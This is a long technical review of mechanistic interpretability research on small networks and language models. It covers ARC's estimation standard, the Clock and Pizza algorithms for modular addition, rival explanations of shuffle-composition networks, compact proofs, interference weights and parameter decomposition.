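Two readers made progress in replies to ARC's post. One found a formula that closely approximates the signals four of the units receive from the network's memory. It uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest arrived, and it accounted for about 99% of the variation overall and about 95% in some subsets. This reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce the pattern and had not looked at much of the network.

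The other reader replaced all the numbers except the largest two with zero, and the network became 100% accurate. Its mistakes must come from interference by the eight smaller numbers, which an account of how it compares the top two would miss. Removing almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy, so the units that ARC left unexplained also matter for accuracy. The reader also found that after a large number arrives, the units switch on and off in a fairly stable sequence. Once that sequence is known, the calculation is linear and much easier to study. Neither reader used these findings to estimate the network's accuracy, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an estimate that matches sampling.

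ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights. Their method follows a whole distribution of inputs through the network. At each layer, it computes the average of each activation, how the activations vary together and, in more detailed versions, how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. For a network 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the best versions had between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation.

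That random network has about 330,000 weights, so the number of weights can't explain why a network with 432 is so difficult. Training fills the weights with patterns that someone has to find, whereas a random network's weights can safely be assumed to contain none. Shape also matters, because Wu and colleagues do not know how to match sampling on random networks that are very deep or narrow, and the 432-weight network is only 16 units wide and applies its weights ten times in a row.

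For this reason, ARC's contest with AIcrowd used random networks as a first step towards trained ones. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and half as deep to give mechanistic methods a better chance. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo then reported ranking about tenth with the kind of method Wu and colleagues had used.

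The rules encouraged contestants to use AI. Henry directed the research for *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (2026), while Anthropic's model Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the report. AI systems may well produce better estimators, but a program that predicts a network's output can be too complicated for anyone to understand. The Alignment Research Center accounts for this in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* by offering separate prizes for methods that improve understanding, and it is less interested in opaque code that an AI has optimised.

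### Would a weaker standard do?

Many researchers would say they understood a network even if they couldn't yet estimate its accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes an attempt to explain a small transformer that Stephen Casper had set as a puzzle. Casper asked for both the rule used to label the training data and the mechanism inside the network. The solvers found the mechanism but not the rule, and argued that the network had never learned the rule. They called the puzzle "solved", with an asterisk. Their result is useful even without an estimate of accuracy, because it shows that the network doesn't do what its training data would suggest.

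Jonas and Kording discuss a standard based on repair, which they take from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. By this standard, someone understands a part if they can describe it well enough to replace it with an artificial one. Researchers could now test ARC's account of the 432-weight network this way, by replacing units 2 and 4 with a program that computes the running maximum and checking whether the network still gives the same answers. If it does, they would have good reason to trust that description, and to trust predictions about the effects of altering those two units, even with the other 11 unexplained.

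People also usually want an explanation to show them how the network works, but an estimate can meet ARC's standard for accuracy and efficiency without doing that. ARC accepts this, describing its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". The engineer's account of the microprocessor is easy to reason with but gives no error rate.

Another difficulty in applying ARC's standard to a language model is that nobody has a formula for the text people type into it. Wu and colleagues list inputs of this kind as an open problem. The figure of 1 in 13,000 depends on drawing the inputs from a normal distribution, which has a simple formula.

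The demanding standard is most valuable for failures too rare to observe. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output of a random network would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Their typical error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. That many samples would almost certainly miss such an event. Even an accurate description of five units in a trained network can't support such an estimate, because the other 11 units might do something different on one input in a million.

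## Is there only one correct explanation of a toy network?

Interpretability researchers have studied modular addition more than any other toy task. The network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number *p*. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, *p* is 12, and three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Several groups have reported that they completely explained networks trained on this task or a closely related one. Other groups then found a different algorithm in similar networks, or disputed the explanation of the same ones.

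### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with *p* = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. It started to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

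The trained network turns each number into a point on a circle. The point for *a* has the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the frequency, which sets how far around the circle each number is from the next. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) · cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) · sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) · cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) · sin(*wb*)

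These are the coordinates of the point for *a* + *b*. A sum that goes past a full turn lands on its remainder, so the network needs no separate step for the division. To score a candidate answer *c*, the output weights multiply the two coordinates by cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) and add the results, which gives

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

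For example, let *p* = 5, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *k* = 1. Neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The two formulas give −0.81 and 0.59, the coordinates of the point at 144 degrees, which is the position of 2. This is correct because 3 + 4 = 7, and 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

| Candidate answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
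| Score with *k* = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with *k* = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum of the two | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but adding a second increases the right answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the runners-up would score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies and adds up the scores.

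A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP units with formulas built from sines and cosines did not change accuracy. By tracking the five frequencies during training, the researchers found that the circuit had formed gradually, well before the sudden jump in accuracy.

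Other researchers have since extended this work. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also learn a small number of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how two-layer networks learn these frequencies during training through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start.

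### A second algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers with *p* = 59. Those with ordinary attention used Nanda's algorithm, which the researchers named the Clock. When they fixed the attention so it didn't vary with the input, the network learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts with points on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score for *c* is

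|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks as the two points get further apart, because their midpoint moves towards the centre, where the lines meet and are hard to tell apart. With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2 modulo 5. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for all three, but the Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. A network using the Pizza therefore needs several circles. Zhong and colleagues' network got 33% of sums right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91% with three.

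The researchers used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for 75%. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input's embedding. The Pizza's scores respond the same way to both inputs, while the Clock's generally do not.

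As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and some may have used both. Most networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. The Clock is still a good explanation of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but anyone who generalized from that network alone would have been wrong about many others that performed the same task with perfect accuracy.

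### Two explanations of the same networks

The Clock and the Pizza explanations describe different networks, so both can be right. A harder case arose when two research groups explained the same kind of network differently.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine shuffles. Given two shuffles of five cards, the network has to output the single shuffle, out of 120, that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Rotations of a circle can represent the numbers in modular addition in the same way. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

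Chughtai and colleagues found that the embeddings consisted almost entirely of two such sets of matrices, which also accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores. Removing the parts that the algorithm needs ruined the network's performance, and removing the rest did not hurt it. Networks that started from different random weights learned different sets of matrices. They concluded that the general algorithm is the same across networks but the details are arbitrary, so explaining one network is not enough to explain another.

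In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design and task but concluded that the network checks where individual cards end up. One unit, for example, might check whether the fifth card ends up in first place. The first shuffle adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the unit, depending on whether it moves the fifth card to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second shuffle adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the card it moves to first place comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to place 2, and the second moves the card in place 2 to first place, the contributions are −2 and 2, which cancel. They cancel only when the two places match, which is exactly when the fifth card ends up in first place.

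The unit outputs zero when its total is negative, so it also outputs zero for some mismatches. A partner with all the signs reversed responds to those mismatches, so both units output zero only when there is a match. With 25 such checks, one for each combination of card and place, the network can identify any shuffle. The shuffles that put a particular card in a particular place form a set called a coset, and Stander and colleagues also found units that respond to other kinds of coset.

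Most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both explanations. Their ablations, for instance, don't distinguish the two, because the parts that matter for the matrices also matter for the cosets. Stander and colleagues therefore tested predictions on which the explanations differ. They found that the great majority of units receive nearly the same input from every shuffle in a coset, which the matrix explanation does not predict. They also replaced the function that sets negative values to zero with one that makes them positive. If the coset explanation is right, this should lower the loss, because one unit can then replace two. The loss did fall, which the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the simplest case, where the matrices are single numbers.

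### One algorithm for all of them?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and the cosets are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 5. The first remainder narrows the options to 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and the second narrows them to 2, 7 and 12. These two sets are cosets, and 7 is the only number in both.

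A prime number such as 59 or 113 has no useful sets of this kind. McCracken and colleagues propose that each unit instead responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie near one another on the circle for that unit's frequency. In the table for *p* = 5, for example, the positive scores go to 1, 2 and 3 when *k* = 1 and to 0, 2 and 4 when *k* = 2, so only 2 is in both sets.

They proved that if a network learns frequencies at random, the number it needs for the correct answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of *p*. The networks they trained matched this result. In networks with one to four MLP layers, they could replace the units with simple waves without losing accuracy. Deeper transformers needed extra terms in their later layers.

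The description by McCracken and colleagues unites the explanations by leaving out how the weights carry out each step. They compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. At that level the Clock and the Pizza are the same, but the Pizza still gives 0 + 2 a weaker score than 1 + 1. Predicting which sums are most likely to fail therefore requires the more detailed description. The claim that all such tasks have the same kind of solution is still a conjecture, since they did not test the many cases between modular addition and shuffling. They also don't know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings cuts the number of frequencies from about half of *p* to a handful.

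### Counting the explanations

In these disputes, researchers compared two or three explanations that someone had already thought of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead searched systematically for explanations of a tiny network. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They asked whether the standard tests in interpretability single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability.

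They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave the right answers after the rest was deleted, and found 85. Then they interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit. An interpretation was valid if the gates' outputs were consistent with the units' activations. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

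One unit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The unit is an OR gate if we count an activation of 1 or 2 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that carry it out. In this more demanding test, the researcher sets some units to the values they would have for a different input, and the output must change exactly as the algorithm predicts. The researchers tested two of the 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates within the network's depth and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

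Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

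These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count as different if they differ by one connection, and the same algorithm counts again if it fits another set of units. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few cases that could show an explanation is wrong. But near-duplicates can't explain why two different algorithms both pass the intervention test.

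Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations as long as each one helps to predict or control the network. Researchers who want a single explanation would need stricter tests, such as requiring it to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear in large language models, but say that someone would have to show why.

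They also considered only explanations made of logic gates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers in the 1990s explained recurrent networks as machines that move between a finite number of states, rather than as circuits.

### Scoring an explanation with a proof

If many explanations pass the same test, scoring them might be more useful than passing or failing them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Their method turns an explanation into a program that reads the weights and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation should give a guarantee closer to the true accuracy, a shorter proof, or both.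 If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy may be too low to be useful, but the guarantee still holds. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that this method can grade an explanation regardless of how the researcher found it.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that rely on this explanation to different degrees.

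| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation; tries all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The division into attention and copying | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Using the network's basic structure made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowered the guarantee by another 25 points. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, so the score seems to reflect how well the explanation fits.

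The main obstacle was that a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is also why ARC does not require proofs. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the leftover errors have no pattern that anyone can describe. Suppose a calculation contains 100 independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They will usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof that can't show they partly cancel has to allow for 1. In the transformers, attention depends on a product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate each matrix closely, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out in full, but that takes the computation that the explanation was supposed to save.

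Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to judge the dispute over shuffles. They also offered a third explanation, in which each shuffle rearranges a small set of points in space. For five cards, these can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, which move as the cards do. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found move the points. The third explanation also accounts for the cosets, because all the shuffles that send a point to the same place have the same effect on it. Both earlier groups had described individual units correctly but had missed how the units work together.

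Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the task. Measuring accuracy by trying every input took 2.20 seconds per network. A check based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. A check based on the coset explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it does not specify how the units multiply.

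For about half of the networks, Wu and colleagues' own explanation also guaranteed nothing. They examined these networks and found that many did not fit the explanation, for example because some of the necessary pairs of points were missing. Without the proofs, they might have assumed they understood all 100.

A high score is strong evidence for an explanation, but a score of zero is only weak evidence against it, because the person who turned the explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Interventions can have the opposite weakness. Stander and colleagues' interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results did little to confirm it, because Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated the interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit.

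### When is a decomposition complete?

A decomposition splits a network's weights or activations into simpler parts that together reproduce what the network does. Researchers sometimes call a decomposition complete when nothing is left over, but a complete decomposition isn't necessarily the only correct one. For example, two people could each account for all of an XOR network's behaviour and still disagree about what its units compute. Two different explanations could also both meet ARC's standard of full understanding.

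Having several explanations is harmless if they describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. Wu and colleagues' explanation implies much of what the two earlier groups saw, and McCracken and colleagues' is compatible with both the Clock and the Pizza. But if one researcher says that part of a network uses the Clock and another says that the same part uses the Pizza, their claims predict different scores, and at least one is wrong. A claim of completeness is therefore more convincing if the researcher has looked for a rival explanation and run an experiment for which the two predict different results.

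Such a claim should also state its level of detail. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered their network's algorithm. They had shown that its MLP layer produces the right products of sines and cosines, but not how it multiplies using units that can only add their inputs and suppress negative values. Two years later, McCracken and colleagues pointed out this gap and offered approximate cosets as a partial explanation. The five frequencies were enough to predict the network's answers and follow its training, but rebuilding the layer by hand would have required the missing step.

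## What does taking apart a whole small language model show?

The networks that add, combine shuffles or find the largest number each do one task with a known rule, so researchers can guess an algorithm and test it. A language model learns thousands of regularities from ordinary text, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers who took whole language models apart in 2026 therefore started from the weights and tried to work out what each piece does.

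### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million connections

The smallest of these models is the one-layer transformer in which the token "IN" pushes so strongly towards "utions". Its individual weights mean little to a reader. One of them might connect "IN" to the 87th of the 256 numbers in the residual stream, but that number doesn't stand for anything in particular. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson, who work at Anthropic, instead calculated how strongly each token pushes every possible next token. To do this, they added up the routes through all 256 numbers:

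*V*(*i*, *j*) = sum over *k* of *E*(*i*, *k*) · *U*(*k*, *j*).

*E*(*i*, *k*) is the *k*th number in token *i*'s embedding, and *U*(*k*, *j*) is the weight from the *k*th number in the stream to the score for token *j*. The result is a virtual weight, the strength of a direct connection that the model does not store as a single number.

They did the same for the model's other direct connections. The MLP layer was an obstacle because its units tend to respond to several unrelated things. They replaced it with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to give nearly the same output using 4,096 features, with a penalty for using many at once. The model has four attention heads and 5,120 possible inputs, one for each of the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary and the 1,024 positions in the text.

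| Direct connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to next-token score | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Feature to next-token score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| Input, through an attention head, to next-token score | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| Input, through an attention head, to feature | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
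| Input to the attention it gives another input | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 105 million |
| Total | | about 331 million |

With a correction for the transcoder's errors, these connections reproduce the model's output exactly. But training could not set each of them separately, because they all pass through the same 256 numbers. If a stream of only two numbers had to link three tokens to three different successors, the model could use three directions 120 degrees apart. Each token would then have a connection of 1 to its own successor and −0.5 to each of the other two, whether or not the −0.5 connections were useful. Turner, Wu and Batson call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

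### Which connections matter?

To find the interference weights, they measured two properties of a connection. Effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions. If *a* lists what the connection adds to each next-token score, then

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var(*a*),

where Var is the variance of those additions, weighted by the probability that the model gives each token. For a connection to a single score, this becomes

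effectiveness = ½ · *w*² · average of *s*² · *p*(1 − *p*),

where *w* is the virtual weight, *s* is how active its source is, and *p* is the probability of the target token. Suppose *s* is 1. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.0008. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, a hundred times as much.

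Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises, on average, when someone removes the connection. The loss on each token is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, in units called nats. For a connection to a single score,

helpfulness = average of [ln(1 − *p*(1 − e^(−*sw*))) + *sw* · *c*],

where *c* is 1 if the target token really comes next and 0 if it doesn't. With a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.2, removing the connection lowers the loss by 0.135 when the target does not come next and raises it by 0.865 when it does. The connection therefore helps overall if its target comes next more than 13.5% of the time. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, the connection between them can only do harm.

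When the text reaches "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, the model correctly predicts that "E" comes next. No single route through the model gives "E" its highest score. The direct route from the current token and its position scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP layer scores "ATION" highest, which would make ACETYLCHOLINATION. The model predicts "E" because all three routes score it fairly highly. The large connection from "IN" to "utions" is only about a thousandth as effective as the best connections from "IN" to a next token. When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted these connections by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second.

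Some features are harder to interpret. One is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in computer code, yet its largest positive connections come from positions in the text. These connections are misleading because the same positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. The useful connections are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which stop the feature from responding to anything but a line break. Attention activates the feature when the surrounding text looks like the right kind of code.

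### Tens of millions of helpful connections

Turner, Wu and Batson then removed connections from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, which lowers that probability by about 7%. When they kept only 1% of the connections, roughly as many as the original model has weights, the model became much worse.

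Even the larger cut leaves 15% of the connections, or about 50 million. Measuring helpfulness for every connection would take too much computation, so the researchers measured it for a random sample of 7,765, using a billion tokens of text. Almost half of the sample helped on average. Tens of percent helped by an amount clearly different from zero, which implies tens of millions of such connections in the whole model.

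The researchers estimate that just 2.4% of the connections, or about eight million, provide 90% of the help. That is still more than the number of original weights, and removing many connections at once could have effects that measuring them one at a time would miss.

They think the main problem is the basis, the set of units they used to describe the model, and that a better way of scoring connections would not help much. They suggest that the model may group tokens by language or part of speech. For example, if any of 1,000 word endings can come before any of 1,000 word beginnings, describing this token by token takes a million connections, but with a single unit for "a new word starts here" it takes 2,000. There may therefore be a simpler description than their list of tokens and features, but they have not found one.

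### How to split weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for better units. It splits each of a network's weight matrices into a sum of simple parts called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction, *v*, and writes another, *u*. Given activations *x*, it calculates the number *v* · *x* and adds *u* times that number to the output.

The same matrix can be split into parts in many ways. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged could be split into one part that copies the first number and another that copies the second. It could also be split into one part that sends the average of the two numbers to both outputs and another that adds half their difference to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both splits are exact. But if only one of the two numbers is non-zero at a time, the first split needs only one part for any given input, while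 the second needs both. Parameter decomposition looks for splits in which each input needs few parts.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes two earlier versions. In Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, each part spans the whole network, and only the parts that most influence the output for a given input stay active. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses the simpler parts described above and trains a second network to predict which of them an input needs. Christensen and Smith applied it to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the other about the golfer Tiger Woods. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing one or two of these made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one man but had little effect on its answer for the other. The experiment located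 two facts and left nearly all of the model undescribed.

In May 2026 researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, decomposed a whole language model using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). As in the stochastic version, a second network gives every part a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each token. Parts with an importance of 1 have to stay, while those with an importance of 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of knowing that Paris is the capital of France, which most prompts don't require.

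To test the importances, the researchers multiply each part by a number between its *g* and 1, run the model and compare its output with the original. The output must stay close to the original for every combination of these numbers, not just when all the unneeded parts are removed together. Testing only that removal could make two parts that cancel out look unneeded. If one adds 5 to a score and the other subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5.

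There are far too many combinations to try. The stochastic version picks them at random, while the adversarial version also searches for the ones that do the most damage. Training adjusts the parts and their importances to reduce a weighted sum of five quantities:

loss = damage from the worst combinations found + damage from random combinations + importance + frequency + leftover.

The importance term adds up *g*, raised to a power that changes during training, over all the parts and tokens. The leftover is whatever the parts don't account for in the original weights. The frequency term discourages a part from doing several unrelated jobs. It multiplies each part's contribution to the importance term by log₂(1 + *n*), where *n* is roughly the number of tokens that need the part. A part that 1,000 tokens need adds about 9,970 to the frequency term. Splitting it into two parts, each needed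 by 500 tokens, reduces that to about 8,970, although the importance term stays the same.

### Ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out the token embedding table, which contains more than half of the parameters. They split the other 28 million weights, in 24 matrices, into at most 38,912 parts, and the trained decomposition used 9,972. When they allowed half, two times or four times as many parts, the number in use stayed about the same. This is some evidence that the number reflects the model rather than the researchers' settings. Transcoders, by contrast, kept using more features as the researchers allowed more.

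The full list of parts is hardly shorter than the list of weights. Each part contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 9,972 parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total. The advantage is that a typical token needs only about 205 parts.

The researchers tested the parts by running the model on them without the leftover.

| Parts used | Loss | Share of training needed to reach this loss |
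|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All parts, with unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier point in its training. Using only the roughly 205 parts selected for each token, the model is about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. Those parts are enough for a working language model, but they don't capture everything the original learned.

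The search for damaging combinations is a harder test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original's with KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore change the output drastically.

Complete resistance to removals may be the wrong goal, because a long enough search can find removals that exploit random interference among unused parts. Worst-case proofs have a similar problem, since they have to assume that small errors all add up. The researchers don't know how much resistance is enough. They suggest requiring it only for removals that someone might actually make, but that would not provide a guarantee about rare inputs.

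### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts of the model that matter for this prediction. Without an adversarial search, they found six parts that form two neat routes. One uses attention to carry information about the princess's gender from "princess" to the next word. The other detects the verb "lost" and makes an object pronoun more likely.

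With only these six parts, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895. The same six parts also work for "The lady lost". But when the researchers searched for damaging combinations of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they don't explain how the full model keeps other predictions down.

When the researchers included the adversarial search in selecting the parts, they kept 150. The worst combinations then lowered the probability of "her" only to 0.443, but even that drop shows that something was missing. They traced the strongest routes among the 150 and did not try to explain the rest. They also note that many other methods for finding circuits don't include an adversarial search and may produce equally misleading small circuits.

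"The prince lost" gave a similar result. The circuit for predicting "his" has 160 parts, 95 of which are also in the circuit for "her". The main route for "his" is less specific to one sex. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six main parts of the "his" circuit, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something in the sentence points to a woman.

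Other parts show how attention works across several heads. One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens, and the model uses it almost everywhere. Another pair links forms of the verb "to be" to an earlier "it". This pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence, a mistake that a description based on what the pair ought to do would miss.

The researchers also edited a part of the model that is active on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output so that the model would predict "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, which is good evidence that they understood that part. However, they deliberately picked an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

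### Describing one weight at a time

A weight-sparse transformer, trained with most of its weights held at zero, may be readable without decomposition. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters.

The researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. They then gave these places to another language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs. Each program looks at a token and its neighbours and predicts whether the weight matters there. For one weight in a model trained on Python code, for example, the winning program checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

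To score a program, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the program predicts that it matters. If *L*₀ is the model's normal loss, *L* its loss without the weight and *L*(*f*) its loss with the weight restored only in the predicted places, then

recovery = 1 − (*L*(*f*) − *L*₀) / (*L* − *L*₀).

They also calculate the recovery from restoring the weight in all the other places, and call this the inverse. The program's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it in the predicted places reduces the increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead reduces the increase only to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2, and the program scores 0.8. A weight passes if its best program scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of the text.

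The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have such a description. The detailed results vary with how strict the test is.

| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
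| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference version of the study, gives the more generous range of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The comparison between the two models trained on stories is the most informative, because they differ mainly in sparsity. The percentages changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the programs, so they are less certain than the order of the four models, which stayed the same.

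All these figures are for non-zero weights in the MLP layers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if zeros are included. This is true but not very informative, because about 99% of the Python model's weights are zero and do nothing.

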